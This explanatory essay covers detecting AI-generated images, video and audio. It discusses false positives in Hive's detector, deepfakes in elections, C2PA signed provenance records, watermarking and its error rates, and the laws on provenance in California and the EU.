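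Hive's detector seems to have made the same mistake about the café video. Blachez and colleagues reproduce an X user's screenshot that shows Hive rating the video 96.9% likely to be AI-generated. Chopra gives the same figure without naming the tool, and says other tools gave the opposite result. A screenshot is weaker evidence than a repeat of the scan, but NewsGuard treated it as genuine, and Hive did not answer two emails about it. NewsGuard suspects that a filter or light edit blurred the background and misled the detector. The light retouching in NewsGuard's test also included blurring the background.

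An editor should have weighed that score against the low prior probability that a government would post a fabricated proof of life. Tal Hagin, an analyst of information warfare, told Chowdhury (2026), in *Is The Israeli PM Alive?*, that proving a fake on an official government account takes far more evidence than proving one on a random TikTok account. If an editor puts the prior probability at 1%, and the detector has the error rates of the worked example, a flag raises the probability that the video is fake to 49%. Hive's real error rates on video are unknown. A 49% chance would justify ringing the café but come nowhere near justifying a report that the prime minister is dead.

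Checks of that kind did show that the video was real. The café published its own photographs of the visit, and Tuquero matched beams and shelves in the video to earlier footage of the interior. Reuters verified the place and date, according to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1495*. Experts with better tools also got it right. GetReal and three teams that examined the video through WITNESS, a human rights organisation, found no sign of AI, though a Northwestern University team got mixed results. Chowdhury thinks these findings made no difference because the public had already made up its mind.

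A better detector would have removed one piece of false evidence, but the rumour began before anyone ran the scan, and believers found a new anomaly whenever someone explained the last one. Sam Gregory, who directs WITNESS, fears the same tactic in higher-stakes cases, such as footage of a missile strike on civilians. He said that AI gives those responsible an "instant alibi" that needs no evidence. The alibi is stronger when a well-known company's detector wrongly labels real footage as fake, so a detector that people consult about atrocities needs a very low false positive rate, even if that means missing more fakes.

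### Elections

Many others besides Guo have warned governments about synthetic media. In January 2024 the World Economic Forum called misinformation the most severe short-term risk facing the world and said AI was amplifying it. The Fulcrum's *AI Disinformation Could Be One of the Biggest Threats* (2026) carried a similar warning a month before the American midterms.

The best-known case came in January 2024, when voters in New Hampshire received phone calls in which a clone of President Biden's voice told them not to vote in the primary. A street magician had made the audio in 20 minutes for $1, according to PolitiFact, and the political consultant who hired him faced a $6 million fine and 13 felony charges.

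A detector could have done little to stop the calls. They went straight to people's phones, so no platform had an upload to scan, and voters had heard the message before any journalist could test a recording. Detection might have helped afterwards by confirming that the voice was synthetic, but the rules against such calls apply whether or not the caller uses AI. A human impersonator could also have read the same script, and a detector would then have correctly classified the voice as human without exposing the deception.

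In *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, Princeton computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan reviewed every case in *WIRED* magazine's database of AI use in elections around the world in 2024. They found no intent to deceive in 39 of the 78 cases. One candidate with laryngitis, for instance, openly used a clone of his own voice to speak to voters. For each of the 39 deceptive cases, they estimated that making something similar without AI would have cost no more than a few hundred dollars.

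They also cite a count by the News Literacy Project, an American nonprofit, which found that "cheap fakes", made without AI, were seven times as common as AI-generated content in misinformation about the 2024 US election. Somebody slowed down a speech by Kamala Harris so that she seemed to slur her words. In India, an editor cut the word "not" from a speech by the opposition politician Rahul Gandhi, so that he appeared to predict his opponent's victory. Neither clip contains the traces of AI generation that detectors are trained to find.

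Real footage with a false caption is harder still. In May 2024 a video of the British MP Rachael Maskell speaking in favour of migration became popular on the online right. It looked fake because the sound didn't match her lips, but Verdict reports that it was real footage from a 2015 rally. A perfect detector would have labelled it real, and people sharing it as recent could have cited that result as proof.

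The review relies on a database of known cases, so it leaves out fakes that nobody noticed and those that circulated only in private groups, a weakness Kapoor and Narayanan partly acknowledge. Their cost argument also works better for one fake than for thousands. Hiring an actor once is cheap, but AI lets a propagandist make a different version for every town. They reply that distribution and demand are the real limits, since false stories mostly reach people who already want to believe them. The evidence from 2024 fits that view, but AI-generated material was still scarce then.

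*How AI muddies the waters ahead of U.S. midterm elections?* (Xinhua, 2026) reports that by October 2026 the Wesleyan Media Project, which tracks political advertising, had identified 220 AI-generated ads worth more than $137 million, up from $50,000 in the 2024 cycle. *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms* (Deck, 2026) gives this later total and attributes 90% of the ads to Republican-affiliated groups.

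James Talarico, the Democratic Senate candidate in Texas, was among the main targets. His opponent, Ken Paxton, released a realistic ad in which a synthetic Talarico delivered remarks the real one had made, with some wording changed and some context removed (Walker, 2026, *AI is making it harder to trust your own eyes this election*). Talarico won. *AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere* (Javaid, 2026) reports that Republican strategists think campaigns are still learning to use the technology.

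Talarico's win alone can't show that the ads had no effect, since he might have won by more without them. Before the election, The Express Tribune (2026) reported that strategists and experts thought such ads were working. The midterms are evidence against the strongest fear, that a flood of fakes would decide elections, but they are weaker evidence about small effects in close races.

Detection would have added little for viewers of these ads, because many of the ads openly used AI. One earlier deepfake of Talarico was labelled "AI GENERATED", KEYT reported. *Generative Propaganda* (2025) found that influencers and political consultants often make their use of AI obvious, or use it to promote their own side, to limit legal and reputational risk. The philosopher Cailin O'Connor told Walker that people can keep a bad feeling about a politician after watching an invented scene, even if they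 know it is invented. A viewer of Paxton's ad would have learned more from a transcript of what Talarico actually said than from a detector's score.

The less visible harm is to trust in genuine material. Nate Persily, who co-directs Stanford's law and AI initiative, told Walker that the main harm is that bad actors can dismiss something real as a deepfake, rather than that fakes will dupe people. *What We Now Know About AI and Elections* (Bode and Groome, 2026) summarises survey results in which one of election officials' main concerns was that AI-generated content might undermine confidence in the voting process.

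Detectors could be more useful to the people who police political advertising. The Wesleyan researchers said that their count was "almost certainly" too low because AI use is hard to detect. About half of American states have laws on campaign deepfakes, many of which only require disclosure. A regulator could scan every ad a campaign files, ask the campaign about the ones that score high, and take days to investigate. Each false alarm would take one email to the campaign. Detectors would not settle every dispute, however. When New York Democrats complained that a Republican candidate for governor had left the required label off an AI-generated ad, the Republican replied that it was satire.

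## Provenance as the alternative: signed records and watermarks

A regulator would have less to investigate if every ad came with trustworthy information about how the campaign made it. Provenance is information about where a file came from and how people have edited it, and it can be attached in two main ways. A signed record is a set of statements stored alongside the picture or sound. It can hold plenty of detail, but anyone can strip it off. A watermark is a signal hidden in the pixels or sound itself, which carries little information but is harder to lose. Hive's blog calls both watermarks despite these differences.

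### One photograph from camera to reader

The leading standard for signed records is C2PA, named after its publisher, the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity. Its backers include Adobe, Microsoft, Google, Amazon, OpenAI and Meta, according to Goldman (2025). Users see the records under the name "Content Credentials".

Suppose a photojournalist covers a protest with a C2PA camera. The technical specification, C2PA's *Content Credentials*, and an explainer from C2PA describe roughly these steps:

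1. The camera writes statements about the picture, such as the camera model, and adds a thumbnail.
2. It computes a hash of the image, which is a short code calculated from the file's data. Changing a single pixel gives a different hash, and nobody has a practical way to make another picture with the same one. Including the hash ties the record to this picture.
3. The camera signs the record with a private key, a secret number that it holds. Anyone can check the signature with a matching public key, but only a holder of the private key can produce it.
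4. The camera embeds the record in the image file, with a certificate in which an outside authority vouches for the signer.
5. A photo editor crops the picture in software that supports C2PA. The software checks the camera's record, notes the result, and adds a second record with a new hash and its own signature.
6. The reader's app recomputes the hash of the cropped picture and compares it with the one in the second record. It also checks the signature, and whether the certificate traces back to an authority on C2PA's list of trusted ones.

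The reader's app can't repeat the hash check on the camera's original, because the published file doesn't contain the uncropped picture. The app has to rely on the editing software's note that the check succeeded.

Web browsers use the same kind of certificate to confirm that they have reached the right site (C2PA, 2025). A signer can also get a timestamp from a trusted outside service to show that the picture existed by a certain time.

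### What a record proves

If every check succeeds, the reader knows who signed the record and that the picture hasn't changed since. The signer is usually a device or a piece of software, since the core standard doesn't cover the photographer's identity. *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media* (2026) objects, however, that the hash can leave out part of the file, called the exclusion range. This range can contain ordinary metadata, which someone could alter without breaking the signature.

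A valid record doesn't show that a scene is what it appears to be. A camera will also sign a photo of a staged event or of a screen, and C2PA warns that provenance alone can't establish whether content is "true, accurate or factual".

Records can still help when detectors can't. A 2015 time-stamp on the video of Rachael Maskell would have corrected the false impression that it was recent. Records can also describe partial editing. C2PA's *Use of Content Credentials to Identify Synthetic and Non-Synthetic Content* (2026) explains that the standard has separate labels for wholly generated pictures, pictures altered with AI, and human edits, and that software can mark the region AI changed. An editor checking one of NewsGuard's retouched war photographs would learn more from a note that AI had blurred the background than from any single detection score.

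A missing provenance record proves nothing about a picture's origin. Most pictures never had one, and screenshots, re-encoding and most upload systems remove existing records, according to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026). C2PA answers "Maybe" to the question of whether people should distrust media without Content Credentials, then advises against assuming anything from their absence.

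A forger can delete the signed record from an AI-generated picture before posting it. *From Forensics to Ecosystems* (2026) argues that this would stop working only if people treated a missing record as suspicious, which would require authentic content to carry records too. Until nearly every camera adds them, this would lead people to distrust genuine footage, such as a video of police violence that a witness filmed on an old phone.

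*On-Device Watermarking* (2025) favours signing authentic recordings in the camera's hardware over marking AI output. This creates better incentives, because photographers who want a picture to be believed have a reason to preserve its record, whereas a mark that identifies a fake is one a forger would want to destroy.

### How a watermark works

A watermarking system has an encoder, which hides a signal, and a decoder, which looks for it later. *SynthID-Image* (2025) describes Google DeepMind's system for images. Its encoder adds the watermark after the generator has made the image, so it works with any generator. Other systems add the watermark during generation.

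One watermarking system tested in *AI-generated Image Detection* (Guo, Hu and colleagues, 2024) hides a string of 32 bits, each a 0 or a 1, in an image. (The lead author is Moyang Guo of Duke University, not Hive's Kevin Guo.) The researchers trained two neural networks together, an encoder and a decoder. The encoder learned to hide the bits without visibly changing the picture, and the decoder learned to read them even after compression, blurring or added noise.

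Editing can still damage a few bits, so the decoder doesn't need a perfect match. Guo and colleagues counted a picture as AI-generated if at least 27 of the 32 bits matched. An ordinary photograph has no hidden bits, but the decoder produces 32 anyway. If the company chose its mark at random, each of these has a one-in-two chance of matching, and the chance of 27 or more matches is

[C(32,27) + C(32,28) + … + C(32,32)] / 2³² = 242,825 / 4,294,967,296 ≈ 0.00006,

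where C(32,k) is the number of ways to choose k bits out of 32. That is about 6 false alarms per 100,000 photographs. Accepting 26 matches would raise it to about 27 per 100,000.

A company can therefore set a watermark's false alarm rate before testing any photographs, whereas Hive has to estimate its detector's rate from samples. Among the 990,000 authentic uploads in the earlier example, the watermark would produce about 56 false alarms, compared with 9,900 for the passive detector.

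The calculation gives the average false positive rate over every mark the company might have chosen, and the rate for its actual mark can differ. If the decoder tends to produce similar bits for many ordinary photographs, a mark that resembles those bits will cause more false alarms. Guo and colleagues make the same distinction. They also measured the false positive rate directly, and it rounded to zero on each of four sets of 1,000 real images. A platform that ran ten companies' decoders would get roughly ten times as many false alarms, still only about 560 in the example.

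The miss rate is harder to control because it depends on what happens to the picture later. If editing gives each bit an independent 10% chance of flipping, the decoder will miss about 9% of marked pictures. If the chance is 20%, the decoder will miss 64%.

### Watermarks and passive detectors compared

Guo and colleagues compared the two approaches on four datasets, each with real images from a different public collection and fakes from a different generator. They used the real images' captions as prompts for the fakes, so that the real and fake images showed similar subjects. The passive detectors had an advantage because the researchers trained and tested them on images from the same datasets.

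The best passive detector averaged 96.5% accuracy, while the 32-bit watermark and a sturdier variant reached 100% on every dataset. Both watermarks also outperformed the passive detectors under every kind of alteration tested. When the researchers trained a passive detector on one dataset and tested it on another, its accuracy was 29% lower on average. Changing the dataset didn't affect the watermark decoder, because it doesn't depend on traces left by the generator.

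The researchers could test Hive on only a small sample because its free website limited them to 100 images a day. They used 100 real images and 100 made with Stable Diffusion 2.1, first unaltered and then with heavy random noise added.

| Detector | Accuracy, unaltered | Accuracy, noisy | Fakes missed, noisy | Real images flagged, noisy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hive | 100% | 88% | 23% | 0% |
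| Illuminarty (passive) | 80% | 57% | 86% | 0% |
| 32-bit watermark | 100% | 100% | 0% | 0% |

These results date from 2024 and involve a generator that is now old. Hive did well again on unaltered images, and the noise made it miss fakes but caused no false alarms.

The comparison favours watermarks because the researchers controlled the generators and had marked every fake. A decoder can catch only fakes that carry a mark. If fewer than 77% of the fakes on a platform carried one, Hive would have caught more fakes than the decoder, even with the noise. Guo and colleagues recommend watermarks where both methods are possible, but say passive detectors remain necessary for unmarked images.

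### Removal, forgery and misused signatures

Anyone can download an open image model, run it on their own computer, and alter it so that it adds no mark. Signed records and watermarks don't help against someone who does this, and the people a platform most wants to catch are the most likely to do it.

Attackers can also remove marks. In the Duke tests, attackers who could query the decoder up to 10,000 times per image rarely defeated the sturdiest watermark. But attackers who knew exactly how the decoder worked could remove or forge every mark tested this way with very small changes to the picture. More recent research achieved near-perfect removal with little loss of quality, according to Young, Vaughan and colleagues (2026) in the Microsoft report *Media Integrity and Authentication*. Although Microsoft co-founded C2PA, they expect that states and organised criminals will be able to defeat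 every provenance method.

Someone can discredit a real photograph by forging an AI watermark onto it, but they may not need to forge one. They could ask an AI tool for a near-identical copy of the photograph, then publicise the copy's genuine watermark as evidence against the original. Young and colleagues describe the same trick with passive detectors, and consider a digital signature on the original file the only trustworthy protection against claims that it is fake.

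That protection depends on devices signing only what they should. In September 2025, a flaw in Nikon's Z6 III let an exact copy of an AI-generated image carry the camera's signature. The camera signed the image itself, so nobody had to steal a key. Nikon revoked all its C2PA certificates, according to Digital Camera World's *Nikon revokes all C2PA image authenticity certificates after major vulnerability exposed*, so honest photographers also lost their proof of provenance.

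PetaPixel's *Nikon Can’t Fully Solve the Z6 III’s C2PA Problems Alone* (2025) reported that, even after revocation, cameras that already had a certificate could keep signing pictures as long as their owners didn't connect them to Nikon's cloud service. Online checking tools also continued to accept pictures from cameras with revoked certificates. Young and colleagues conclude that signatures from an offline camera deserve high confidence only if its hardware has a secure area to protect the signing process.

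### Adoption and the new laws

Leica sold the first consumer camera with C2PA in October 2023. Canon and Nikon later added it to some models, and Google added it to its Pixel 10 phone in 2025. But most cameras in use still don't sign their pictures.

Companies that make generators moved faster in 2026. In May, OpenAI announced in *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (2026) that its images would carry Google's SynthID watermark as well as the C2PA records it had been adding since 2024. It also released a public tool that checks for both. It extended the watermark and the tool to audio in July, and its provenance work to text in the European Union in October. The tool covers only OpenAI's own output, and its result is inconclusive when it finds no signal.

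Google, Meta and TikTok have public checkers too. A European Broadcasting Union survey (EBU, 2026) found that Google's checker could miss a photograph of a screen showing a Google-made image. The survey also cites a Reuters analysis in which Meta's checker failed on some of Meta's own images after cropping, a very common edit.

Two laws now push companies to adopt provenance measures, and new duties under both took effect on 2 August 2026. California's AI Transparency Act requires generators with at least a million users to put a hidden disclosure in their output, offer a visible one, and provide a public detection tool. From January 2027, large platforms will have to check posts for provenance data, show it to users and, where technically feasible, preserve it. This would address one of the main ways records now disappear. Sites that host AI models will also be barred from knowingly offering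 generators that don't mark their output, although copies already downloaded will still work. Camera makers must offer provenance on new devices from January 2028.

The EU's AI Act requires providers to mark synthetic output in a machine-readable form, as far as technically feasible. Fines can reach 3% of global revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. Providers had until 2 December 2026 to make their content detectable.

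Early compliance was poor. In August 2026 Indicator, a publication for people who investigate online deception, worked with WITNESS to examine 13 companies, including Google, Meta, OpenAI, Midjourney and the voice generator ElevenLabs. Seven appeared to have no dedicated public detector. Recognising images from its own company's generator is the easiest task a detector can have, but only one of the remaining companies had a detector that recognised all of them. A single miss was enough to fail, so the result doesn't show how often the other detectors were wrong.

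California's law calls for marks that are "permanent or extraordinarily difficult to remove" where feasible, but it also requires a public tool that forgers can use to check whether they have removed a mark. Young and colleagues recommend extra safeguards, such as using several watermarks at once, before companies open their decoders to the public.

### Combining the methods

Hive calls provenance marks "an additional layer of detection" and says they are too easily lost to rely on. It also objects that only the company that made an image can reliably read its invisible watermark, so a platform has to check many systems. Hive has a commercial interest in this argument because it sells detection tools, but C2PA and OpenAI also acknowledge that provenance records can be lost. Having to check many systems is slightly less of a problem since OpenAI adopted Google's watermark, though each company's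 checker is still mainly for its own content.

Hive already uses signed records. Its software returns any C2PA data it finds in an image, though its guide for developers, *Image and Video Detection*, warns that such data can be "stripped or falsified" and advises customers to consider the whole response. In the guide's example, Hive's detector gave a near-certain score that AI had made the picture, but scored Flux at 98% as the source and OpenAI's GPT-4o at 1%. The C2PA data listed ChatGPT and GPT-4o. If the example is a real scan and the data are genuine, the detector was right that AI had made the picture, and the C2PA data corrected its error about the source.

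Watermarks and signed records can also support each other. A generator can save a copy of the record online and hide the copy's reference number in the image as a watermark. If a platform strips the record, a checker can read the number and retrieve the saved copy. Young and colleagues consider this link the most promising route to high-confidence results. The record's hash won't match a recompressed picture, so someone may still have to compare the picture with the record's thumbnail. When a watermark and a record disagree, *Trustworthy synthetic visual media* (2026) suggests investigating.

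The earlier example of a million uploads, 10,000 of them fake, shows what each method might add. Suppose 60% of the fakes carry a readable watermark and half of the authentic uploads carry a valid camera record. Both figures are invented, and the second is far above today's level. The passive detector has the same error rates as before but checks only the uploads that have neither a readable watermark nor a valid camera record.

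| Methods in use | Fakes missed | False alarms | Share of flags that are right |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Passive detector alone | 317 | 9,900 | 49% |
| With watermarks | 127 | 9,955 | 50% |
| With watermarks and camera records | 127 | 4,978 | 66% |

Watermarks reduce the misses but barely affect the false alarms, nearly all of which come from the passive detector. Camera records halve the false alarms by clearing authentic pictures before they reach the detector. About 99% of the watermark flags are correct, so a platform could label those items automatically and send only the detector's flags to human reviewers.

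The figure of 127 misses is probably too low. Once watermarks have caught the fakes from cooperative companies, the detector must catch those made with open models or stripped of their marks, and some people will also have altered the files to evade detection. Young and colleagues see detectors as the main defence against these fakes. They also warn that a detector's remaining misses can do more damage as its reputation improves, because people will trust its verdicts.
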